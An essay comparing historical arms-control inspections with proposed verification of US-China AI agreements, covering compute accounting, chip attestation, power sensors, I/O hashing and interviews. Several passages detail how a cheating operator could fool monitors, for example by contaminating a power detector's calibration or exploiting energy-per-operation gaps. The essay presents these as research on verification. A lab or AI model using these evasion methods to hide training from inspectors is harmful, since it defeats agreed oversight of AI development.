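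American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not endangered Saddam, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse full inspection and the war would not have happened. This claim is too confident, because Saddam also had reasons to let Iran believe he might have such weapons, and an American government that wanted him gone might have acted against him even if inspectors had cleared Iraq.

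The Arms Control Association reported that by February 1999 the nuclear inspectors had still managed to get a fairly complete picture of the Iraqi program and remove all the weapons material they knew of. The State Department's spokesman argued that Iraq should not count as a precedent because other states accept inspection voluntarily. The distinction matters, because a state that agreed to inspection can expel inspectors it suspects with much less risk of being bombed. But the American decision to use the inspectors' equipment did not depend on whether Iraq had consented, and the temptation to do so would also exist under a voluntary agreement.

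### The United States refuses

Two years later the United States turned down inspection of its own laboratories. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides no way to check whether states comply. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol under which they would declare certain laboratories and factories and let inspectors visit some of them. By the summer of 2001 they had a 218-page draft.

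On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the United States would not accept the Biological Weapons Protocol. He argued mainly that inspectors would not find violations and would put legitimate secrets at risk (Mahley, 2001, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*).

Mahley based his argument about detection on a comparison with chemical weapons. Few plants make the ingredients for nerve gas, and they need special equipment, so a government can list them and inspectors can visit each one regularly. But almost any sizable biological laboratory could do weapons work. He thought the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Any list of sites would be incomplete, inspectors could visit only some of those on it, and most would be in countries unlikely to be making weapons. He said American officials had also considered the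 most intrusive visits physically possible and concluded that even these would not give reliable answers.

The secrets were partly commercial. A drug company's production capacity shows how large it expects its market to be, and the way it arranges its equipment may make it more efficient than its competitors. Mahley doubted that covering things up would help much, because inspectors could learn a lot from ordinary-looking details, and a company that hid too many of them would look guilty. Other secrets were military. The United States had the largest germ-weapons defense program of any country in the talks, and so, he said, "more national security equities directly at risk."

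Mahley thought visits would reveal too little about weapons and too much about everything else. Both complaints can be true because the same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain one month and anthrax the next. A visitor can see its size and design at once but may learn nothing about what its owner plans to do with it. This problem was worse than the one in Coe and Vaynman's model, where a state can always prove its innocence by revealing enough.

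Other experts thought he exaggerated. James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador, told Congress that the protocol was imperfect but would improve American security, according to the introduction to Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). In Britain, Pearson, Dando and Sims called the US rejection a huge mistake and its reasoning illogical in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001). The Acronym Institute reported that Japan expressed disappointment and Canada expressed regret. The talks collapsed that summer (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

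That September the press revealed some secret American research on defense against germ weapons. The Harvard Sussex Program's *CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2001) argued that other states would have been reassured if Washington had routinely declared the location and general nature of such work, but that the same information looked suspicious when it leaked. This is a good answer to Mahley on declarations, which need not include technical details, but it is less persuasive on visits to company plants. Since no visits took place, it is unknown how many commercial secrets inspectors would have learned.

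### Which states refuse?

Of the four governments, only Iraq's had its fear of spying tested, and it was largely right about the eavesdropping. The other three had secrets that inspectors might have discovered, but no one knows what the inspectors' governments would have done with those secrets.

| State | Position at the time | What inspectors might have learned | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1932–34 | A leading naval power with low stocks | How poorly prepared it was | Resisted permanent inspection |
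| Soviet Union, 1962–63 | Behind in nuclear forces | Where its missiles were and how few it had | Offered two or three visits a year, then none |
| Iraq, 1991–98 | Defeated and under sanctions | How Saddam protected himself | Admitted inspectors but obstructed them at palaces and security offices |
| United States, 2001 | Ahead in biodefense, with many biotechnology firms | Production methods and defensive research | Rejected the protocol |

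Weakness does not predict refusal very well. The United States was strong when it refused, and Britain was short of particular supplies but not weak overall. Many weak states accept inspectors. More than 180 countries have agreements that let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material, and most of them could not defend themselves against a great power. The wish to protect valuable technology explains the American refusal in 2001, but it has little to do with Britain's concern about its empty stores or Saddam's objection to inspectors in his bedrooms.

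A state's weakness predicts its resistance to inspection less well than whether inspectors would have to enter places that hold secrets a rival could use against it. The best evidence is that the same government treated different sites differently. Iraq was just as weak and faced the same inspectors at every site, but it resisted mostly where Saddam lived and where his guards worked. In July 1963 Khrushchev likewise offered inspectors access to railway junctions and airfields but not missile bases. Weakness matters mainly because it increases the damage that a discovered secret can do.

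This explanation is easy to apply to a refusal after the fact, since every government has some secret that an inspector might have seen. A proper test would identify the secrets at each site beforehand and include both agreements that states accepted and ones they refused. Coe and Vaynman include the INF Treaty, which the two sides signed after narrowing the inspections to protect unrelated secrets. But they chose cases from a few large arms races, and the four disputes here are well known because somebody refused or complained, while uneventful inspections get little attention.

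The cases also cannot show how often inspectors spy. Iraq is the one documented example among them, but it may have been unusual, because the United States was trying to overthrow the government it was inspecting. Other operations may have stayed secret. The hidden antennas became public only because American officials talked to a reporter, nearly three years after technicians installed them.

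## What would inspectors of AI laboratories and data centers learn, and what can be shielded?

Inspectors checking an agreement on AI would spend much of their time in data centers, large buildings full of specialized chips. These chips supply compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. In a training run, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well. The final numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. The weights of a leading AI model would fit on a few portable drives, so an inspector could steal the model itself, while a Soviet visitor to an American airfield could have photographed a bomber but not taken it home.

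The agreement might be fairly modest. Daley imagines one under which the United States and China would have to declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute and allow monitoring of it. Both could keep developing AI, but neither could as easily surprise the other. Engineers measure the size of a run by the number of arithmetic operations in it. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, so 10,000 of them would need about 290 days to reach that threshold.

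*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, breaks the problem into parts. For this rule, inspectors would have to confirm that declared runs are what the operator says they are, that known data centers are not doing other large runs, and that nobody has a hidden data center.

Much of the inspectors' work in known data centers would be bookkeeping, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors check it, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, and a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 70 million, or 8 percent. If inspectors can account for more than 92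 percent of the year's chip-hours, too few remain for a secret run of that size.

How much the inspected state has to reveal depends on the method, and methods that need little or no access reveal the least. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods into this group, those that need the suspected state's permission, and those that depend on special rules for hardware.

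### Satellites, power and sales records

A government can look for data centers without anyone's permission, because data centers use a lot of electricity and their cooling equipment is visible from above. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site just under that size could therefore pass the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about ten months without being found.

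The research group Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate data centers that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a government that searched harder would find more. Epoch also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and 3.36 million to small companies and unknown owners. One percent of that last group is more than 30,000 chips, enough for several hidden sites.

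These methods show a data center's location and rough size, but not what its chips are doing. That information would help someone plan an attack on the building or its power supply, but a rival can gather it without an agreement, so a state gives up little by accepting this monitoring. The power company's electricity records would reveal more, because hourly figures might show when a large run began or how often the site broke down. Monthly totals would hide most of that but still show whether a declared site was much larger than its owner claimed.

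### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin simple physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would visit declared data centers, count the chips, and install cameras to make sure none were removed. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, three firms supply the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could follow each new chip to the data center that installs it. This would not find chips hidden before the agreement began.

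A chip count reveals how much compute a country has, which is itself important intelligence. Serial numbers may also reveal who supplied the chips, including any that arrived despite export controls. Inspectors inside the building would see how the operator connects and cools its chips. They might also notice that the whole site depends on a single electrical transformer, which would help a saboteur. Daley adds that a monitor might learn how quickly a state could mobilize its compute and which sites support its military or intelligence agencies.

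Managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets, could hide much of this from inspectors. The host could cover the cooling and power equipment, lead inspectors along a fixed route, and let them read serial numbers without opening the cabinets. Cameras could face the doors instead of the screens. Inspectors would still learn the number of chips, which is what the inspection is meant to check.

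Chips could also report their location, so that nobody would have to enter the building. A server at a known place would send a chip a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds must be within 200 kilometers of the server. This is a simple kind of attestation, a cryptographically signed report from hardware about what it is or what it has run. The inspecting state might learn only the chip's general location. The main weakness is that anyone who extracted the key could reply from somewhere else, and Scher and Thiergart think chips would need better protection against tampering.

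Military work is harder to protect this way, since the same data center may serve customers, researchers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. The two states could agree to move secret work to separate buildings that inspectors do not enter. But about 8,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in a year. An exempt site with more chips could break the rule, so inspectors would want to count its chips or monitor them some other way. An armed service that uses AI widely might find the limit too low.

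### Watching what the chips do

Operators already keep logs of which jobs run on which chips, and could give them to inspectors. But a dishonest operator could omit a run, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. Accurate logs also reveal a good deal about a laboratory. Daley points out that even summary reports covering many months may show how often it runs experiments and how reliable its chips are.

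To keep an operator from altering its logs, inspectors can hold hashes of the logs instead of reading them. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the code, and nobody can feasibly work backward from the code to the file. The operator keeps the records, but if it changes one after inspectors have the hash, they will find out when they ask to check that record.

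*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would hash all data entering or leaving a data center. The operator would store the data, and the inspectors would receive the hashes. The inspectors could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a separate secure facility, which would check the records without showing them to the inspectors. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

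The device would make it difficult to get the results of a hidden training run out of the building, provided inspectors guarded the site well enough to rule out a secret cable or transmitter. It would not stop the run itself. Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, though they expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months.

Inspectors could also attach sensors to the power supply. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor to the supply of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current during permitted work. A program then raised an alarm whenever the current differed from that pattern. It detected all 188 episodes in which hidden training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

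The system was much easier to defeat while the inspectors were setting it up. Kimpson tuned the alarm on 340 five-second recordings of permitted work. Adding 18 recordings of training, 90 seconds in total, made the system miss one kind of hidden training completely. An operator could do the same by running some training while inspectors made their recordings, and they would not notice because the system still raised no alarm on permitted work. The test also used a single chip and a very small model, and the simulated cheater did not adapt to the detector.

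Kimpson, Baker and Graham asked how much hidden work even a perfectly accurate power meter could miss. They measured Nvidia's A100, an older chip. An operation in a common number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. A cheater could run the declared work at 1.10 picojoules per operation and let inspectors assume 2.19. The difference could power hidden operations in another format, which used as little as 0.51 picojoules each. Since (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 is about 2.1, each declared operation could hide two undeclared ones.

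The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The two limits meet when declared work fills 42 percent of the chip's capacity. At that point the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the chip could have done in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the chip performs operations faster in the format used for the hidden work. The 1.16 figure assumes the best case for the cheater in every respect, but Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 on the same measure.

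If inspectors could re-run the declared work under the same conditions, and the operator accepted several other restrictions, the limit fell to 0.059. This is a great improvement, but the limit might still be too high for a large site. At the same fraction, 100,000 H100s would have an unexplained capacity of almost 2 × 10²⁶ operations a year at the chips' top speed.

Power sensors may reveal secrets even though they never touch the data. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers recovered a model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions or memory traffic. The two states would have to agree on what a sensor could record, much as the Open Skies Treaty of 1992 limited cameras. A slow meter that records only total energy would reveal less than one that takes 200,000 readings a second, as Kimpson's did, but it would probably be worse at distinguishing training from other work.

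Limiting connections between chips may reveal less than any of this. Chips training a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot answering a question sends only a little text. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, perhaps 128 at a time, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would have to check the cables and watch the building, but they would not need to see any code. The operator could no longer use those chips for large training runs, including permitted ones.

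### Re-running part of a training run

A stronger test of a declared run is to repeat part of it. During training, the operator saves copies of the unfinished model at regular intervals and gives inspectors a hash of each. Later, the inspectors choose two neighboring copies. Someone loads the first, runs the declared code on the declared data, and checks whether the result matches the second. The match may not be exact, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes a similar method for customers of AI companies, therefore allows small differences.

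If the samples match, inspectors have good evidence that the operator trained this model as declared and used about as much compute as it claimed. They learn nothing about undeclared runs, so they still have to account for the remaining chip-hours.

Whoever re-runs a laboratory's computations needs its weights, training data and code, which are its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest using a data center that both sides trust not to leak, though they call this a "tall order." Both governments would have to be satisfied with its chips, software, guards and wiring.

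The other possibility is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. Before the operator sends in its model, the chip attests to which program is running. The program then compares the two copies and releases only the answer. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a feasibility study from April 2026, Nvidia's version suits limited checks on a single chip but not yet whole training runs across hundreds or thousands of chips. Inspectors who re-run training can work with short samples, but even one training step of a large model needs more than one chip, so this limitation affects them too.

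Cryptography could in principle remove the need for a sealed room. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computer carried out a calculation correctly and reveals nothing else about it. Such proofs require a great deal of computation for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a way to check a finished model's answers with less computation, partly by revealing some of the values inside the calculation, and so some information about the model. A company checking a supplier may accept this, but a government protecting its best model from a rival would probably prefer a zero-knowledge proof despite the extra computation.

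### Interviewing the staff

A secret training run needs engineers, technicians and managers, and any of them might tell an inspector about it. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programs relatively simple to set up. How well these methods would work depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a much more intrusive system called whole-lab inspection. Inspectors would have access to a laboratory's digital information, work alongside its employees, question them about their projects and examine the equipment by hand. This could begin without new chips or sensors, and hiding a large run from the inspectors would be very hard. They would also learn nearly everything the laboratory knew, including untried research ideas. The proposal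 compares them to inspectors of banks and nuclear power plants, but those usually work for the host country's government or an international agency, while some of the laboratory inspectors would come from a rival state.

Interviews are the hardest kind of access to shield. An engineer explaining why a run was legal may reveal a training method in passing, and a conversation can't be reduced to a hash. Inspectors would also learn who the most important people were, which would help a foreign intelligence service or a competitor recruit them. A list of agreed questions and a government representative in the room would help, but an employee would be unlikely to report a violation in front of that representative. Baker and colleagues suggest confidential whistleblower programs with a narrow scope, which would let employees report a violation without discussing everything else. These programs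 would still need a way to protect employees from their own government.

### Examining a model

Daley's declaration rule gives warning of large training runs without requiring inspectors to examine a finished model. They would need to examine one only if the agreement limited what models can do, for example by requiring tests of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The two governments' choice of rule therefore determines how close inspectors come to the weights.

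If an agreement did call for tests, Scher and Thiergart propose running them in a trusted execution environment that accepts only code both sides have approved. A hash of the weights could show that the model being tested is the one the operator trained or deployed. Otherwise the operator might present a weaker model and keep the dangerous one elsewhere. The inspectors would receive the results but not the weights.

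The results are sensitive too. A rival can learn from a hacking test score what the other side's AI might do in a conflict, and the model's full answers might help the rival train a similar one. Reporting only whether the model passed would reveal less. The examiners also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer who saw them in advance could train a model to pass, and questions about weapons may contain dangerous information. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing AI models is at an early stage, so even a test that leaked nothing might pass an unsafe model.

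### Who checks the shield?

Inspectors fear that the operator has altered a sensor or a sealed chip to give false reports, while the operator fears that the same equipment secretly sends the operator's data to the inspectors. Iraq had reason to share the operator's fear in the 1990s, when American technicians hid antennas in the relay stations that carried the United Nations' video. If only one side can examine a shield, the other has to take its word for what the shield does.

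Joint ownership does not solve this by itself, since a chip has billions of parts that are too small to check by eye. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which found that no single technique for checking a chip for tampering was good enough against a highly capable attacker. An attacker could add a malicious circuit to part of the design, alter the material of a few transistors at the factory, or swap the chip inside its package. A software update could not repair any of these.

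Their own device avoids the problem by letting each side do its own checking on processors it trusts, so the two sides don't have to trust the same one. The hashes travel to the inspectors as light in a glass fiber, and a passive splitter, which contains no electronics, sends an identical copy to the operator. The operator can recompute the hashes from its own records and confirm that nothing else went out.

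A cheating operator might still hide data in the small random numbers that network equipment puts into every message. The device overwrites these numbers with new random ones, but neither side would let the other choose them. The two sides can generate them jointly with a coin-flip protocol. In a simple version, each side picks a secret number and sends the other a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers and add them. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, because the hash would no longer match, so neither controls the total.

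These precautions apply to one device at a time. Daley argues that a whole inspection system needs "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can verify for itself what inspectors collected, what they kept and whom they told. He mentions recent work on measuring and reducing leaks in six limited verification tasks, but calls it conjecture that anyone could do the same for a full system facing a hostile government. Inspectors could combine harmless reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers. They could also store the reports and analyze them years later with better AI, so the operator would have to decide what to release without knowing what that AI could infer from it.

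### How much of this works today?

Baker and colleagues reviewed the available methods for verifying compliance in 2025 and grouped them into six layers. They think each layer could eventually be enough on its own and that a state using several would be much harder to deceive.

| Layer | Readiness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Some versions are already common | States may not trust the supplier, and may have to replace insecure chips |
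| Network taps between chips | Could fit existing chips | Nobody has yet shown that the recorded traffic proves a cluster ran only its declared work |
| Power meters and other sensors | Could fit existing chips | Analysts need a trusted cluster to check the declared work |
| Whistleblower programs | Close to ready | Loyal employees may stay silent |
| Interviews | Close to ready | Employees may lie successfully |
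| National intelligence | States already have it | Other countries can't easily check its conclusions |

They expected that a determined state could get around the first three layers until researchers had made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart similarly found that most of the methods they studied needed years of development, though they stressed that governments willing to grant more physical access could often do without the missing technology. That access would work for detecting violations, but it would make the espionage problem worse. If two governments needed an agreement next year, they would have to rely mainly on visits, cameras and interviews, the methods that are hardest to shield. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, lists the trade-off between transparency and security among the main challenges for AI agreements, along with the burden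 of proving a negative, in this case that no secret run took place.

In November 2026, researchers from the United States, China and Europe published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), which discusses three complementary approaches called oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by the names, oversight probably covers visits and interviews, proof covers hashes and re-running, and infrastructure covers features built into chips or networks. The researchers say that some methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. It may help that Chinese and American researchers are working on this together, since each side will have to convince its own government that the equipment is safe.

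Engineers have started building some of the equipment. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodo, the hardware company that hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment, is building a pilot system that uses network taps and re-runs work on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing operates a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes, which should make its results more informative than a company's own demonstration.

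These projects are still far smaller than the data centers they would have to monitor. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets demanding standards for checking that chips meant to serve customers are not secretly training a model. Inspectors would have to account for more than 95 percent of the computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes so that a hidden training run would lose its progress, or check the outputs so closely that almost no hidden data could leave. Any one of these might be enough, but the essay reports no known prototype that had met any of them.

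Even perfect monitoring of known data centers would miss hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the detection of hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail, as it becomes possible to break the rules with smaller sites. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a threshold that covers every important run today may miss some in a few years. The governments could lower the threshold, but they would then have to inspect more and smaller sites and would learn more about each other's ordinary business. Daley adds that some new abilities come from letting a finished model work longer on a problem, which does not require a new training run.

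Inspectors also have to discover an illegal run before the operator finishes training the model and copies the weights, because they can't undo it afterward. Re-running samples gives strong evidence, but the results may come weeks after the training they check. Kimpson's sensor raised the alarm within seconds, but an alarm shows only that the current looked unusual. To find out why, inspectors would have to ask for logs or enter the building, and the operator would have to decide quickly how much to show them.

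## Would a state behind in AI refuse inspection as the Soviet Union did?

In 2026 this is mainly a question about China. Its companies make the strongest AI models outside the United States, but they have far fewer advanced chips than American companies do. Its government has also kept the size of its nuclear forces secret for decades.

### How far behind is China?

The gap in compute is large. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, has a data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the site's power capacity from satellite photographs of its cooling equipment and combined this with figures for Huawei's chip sales. They think the site has about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type, with the combined computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. SpaceX's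 Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity. Of the Chinese sites Cottier and Bye reviewed in depth, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Huawei also trails in production. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the number of chips by performance per chip and expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia.

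Chinese models are much closer to the American ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the best publicly available closed models with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. On 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the same score as a model that the American company Anthropic had released 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, using a different index, found that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the real gap could be larger or smaller than three months.

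### What inspectors could find out

It isn't clear how Chinese companies have stayed within a few months of the leading companies with so much less compute. They may train models more efficiently, use more foreign chips than anyone has counted, or rely on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Inspectors might discover which of these mattered most, and China has reasons to hide all of them.

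The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors count 50,000 chips in a Chinese data center and notice that 5,000 are Nvidia chips China is not allowed to buy. Nvidia could trace the serial numbers to the distributor that first bought them. The American government could then cut off that distributor, and China would lose its future shipments. The inspectors would need only the total to check a limit on training, but they would also learn where the chips came from.

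Some Western writers want this kind of information to enforce the controls. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government needs better data on how China uses compute, partly to find out how buyers get around the existing rules. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected data center inspections by a country's own regulators to help show that nobody had diverted or smuggled chips. Foreign inspectors looking at the same chips would learn the same thing.

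Smuggling alone could not close the gap in chip production. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. But a country this short of chips and memory has more reason to protect whatever foreign supply it has.

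Distillation would be harder to spot than a smuggled chip, because inspectors would have to examine training data. If they did, they might recognize answers that came from an American model. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) mentions accusations of AI theft among the obstacles to cooperation. Proof from an inspection would help American companies block the accounts involved and embarrass a government that presents its AI industry as self-reliant.

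The chip shortage is already public knowledge. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Huawei put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand in China. But the severity of the shortage is uncertain. Cottier and Bye's figure for Horinger could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. The Council on Foreign Relations says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's chip production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. That is very hard to reconcile with a gap of 25 to one, since both could be true only if Nvidia increased its own output at least eightfold in a year. A count by inspectors would settle such disagreements.

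Khrushchev feared that the Americans might attack if they learned how weak the Soviet Union was. China has hundreds of nuclear warheads, so the United States is unlikely to attack it just because it is short of chips. China has more reason to worry about economic pressure. American supporters of export controls could argue that the controls were working and should stay if inspectors found few advanced chips, or that they needed tightening if inspectors found many. Either result could hurt China, so its government would want a promise that nobody would use the findings to argue for export controls. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that such a promise would be hard to believe.

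Sabotage is another danger. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. Inspectors inside the buildings at Horinger might notice weak points, although an attacker could find the site without their help. Cottier and Bye could even tell from the small number of cooling towers that one of its three zones probably had no powerful AI chips. Losing this one site would hurt because, by their estimate, it had taken 11 percent of all the 910C chips that Huawei had sold.

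### What China says about nuclear transparency

The Chinese government has long argued that openness about nuclear forces is a heavier burden for the weaker side. When it tested its first bomb in 1964, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and its diplomats maintain that openness about intentions matters more than openness about numbers. They also want the countries with the largest arsenals to disarm first. In July 2020, the United States had more than ten times as many warheads as China, and the Trump administration was pressing China to join its arms talks with Russia. Fu Cong, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, answered that China would gladly take part if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level.

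Li Bin, an arms control scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, explained the military reasoning in 2003. China had a small nuclear force and relied on uncertainty about its size. An attacker that did not know how many missiles China had could not be sure of destroying them all, and any that survived could destroy American cities. An exact count would have weakened this protection. A country with thousands of warheads gives up much less by publishing a total, because an attacker still cannot destroy them all.

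This is close to what the Soviet leaders feared in 1955, but it doesn't explain everything China has done since. By 2025 China had about 600 warheads, roughly twice as many as five years earlier, and still had not published a total. The United States keeps several thousand, so China may feel it is too far behind to be open, or secrecy may have become a habit. China also stopped nuclear arms control talks with the United States in July 2024, but it gave American arms sales to Taiwan as the reason.

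China has admitted inspectors to chemical plants since 1997 under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the 1990s negotiations for a complete nuclear test ban, it accepted on-site inspection in principle but wanted to make visits difficult to approve. It proposed that each inspection require the votes of two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member council, and the negotiators settled on 30 votes. A state that thinks this way might agree to AI inspections if it had a large say in when they happened.

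The nuclear argument applies only partly to AI. Hidden missiles protect a country because some might survive an attack and be fired back. A hidden data center gives no such protection unless the armed forces depend on it, and large ones are hard to hide. China could reasonably use Li's argument to keep inspectors away from military AI, but the argument is a weaker reason to stop them counting chips at a commercial site that satellites have already photographed.

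### Why inspection might suit the weaker side

Chinese companies publish much of what an inspector would want to know about their models. The timeline of important open-weight releases in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four from February to August 2026, all from Chinese companies. Anyone can download these models and test what they can do. Lambert distinguishes such releases from fully open ones, which include the training data and code, so an inspector can use the weights to measure a model's capabilities but may not learn how its developer trained it. The companies may have stronger unpublished models, and China's armed forces may have their own.

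Some of the other secrets leak anyway. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, discusses Huawei's AI systems and his company's computing equipment. It also considers whether the Chinese company Meituan could have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, as it says it did. Outsiders can judge whether this is plausible, but only someone with access to the chips or their records could confirm it, so inspection would help a company that was telling the truth.

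Secrecy may also make a rival overestimate the weaker side, as it did when American analysts predicted hundreds of Soviet bombers that were never built. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that published estimates of China's data center capacity differed by a factor of 15. These estimates cover every kind of data center, so they are weak evidence about AI chips in particular, but such a wide range still leaves an American official plenty of room to assume the worst. If the real figure is low, China might benefit from letting inspectors confirm it, provided the United States responded by slowing down rather than pressing its advantage.

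China would also learn about American models earlier. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an American laboratory trains a model for four months and then uses it privately for two. Without an agreement, China may not learn of the model until its release. If the laboratory had to declare the run in advance, China would have six months' notice. It might not have enough chips to train an equally good model by then, but it could prepare its computer networks for a model better at hacking. The United States would gain less from notice of a Chinese run if its own companies already had a stronger model.

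Open Skies would have given the Soviet Union less warning than this, because it left out American bases abroad. An AI agreement that covered only data centers inside each country could leave a similar gap, since companies from both countries can rent compute abroad.

The leading state could also offer something in return. Belfield proposed that governments let a country import advanced chips only if it accepts oversight and meets agreed safety rules. This is like the better share that the stronger state offers in Coe and Vaynman's model, and it is more than Eisenhower offered Khrushchev. The chips would be worth a great deal to China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give it more computing power than its own factories could produce before 2028 or 2029. The Council uses this figure to argue against selling them. If China accepted the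 bargain, it would also depend on a supplier that could stop deliveries, a position it has spent years trying to avoid.

### Why the leader might refuse

Daley argues that the leading state may be the one to refuse monitoring. He thinks an agreement to declare large training runs could appeal to both countries only if both expect to keep developing AI and neither believes that a small, temporary lead will become a lasting monopoly. Each must also care more about avoiding a sudden, expensive effort to catch up after a surprise than about hiding its work.

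Daley reasons that if a large enough lead in AI would last, warning the other side would weaken the leader's advantage. The state that expected to fall behind might welcome the warning, but the leader would have no reason to take part, and verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. He also points out that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it, and that a race for a permanent monopoly may have no comparable basis for restraint.

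The argument depends on how likely the leader thinks a permanent lead is, and even a small chance can be enough for it to refuse monitoring. Suppose the United States values such a lead at 100 and values warning about Chinese training runs at 2. If giving China the same warning would halve the chance of a permanent lead, the United States should accept monitoring only if it puts the chance without monitoring below 4 percent. At 10 percent, it would give up 5 to gain 2. These numbers leave out any danger a race poses to the United States, which could make monitoring more attractive.

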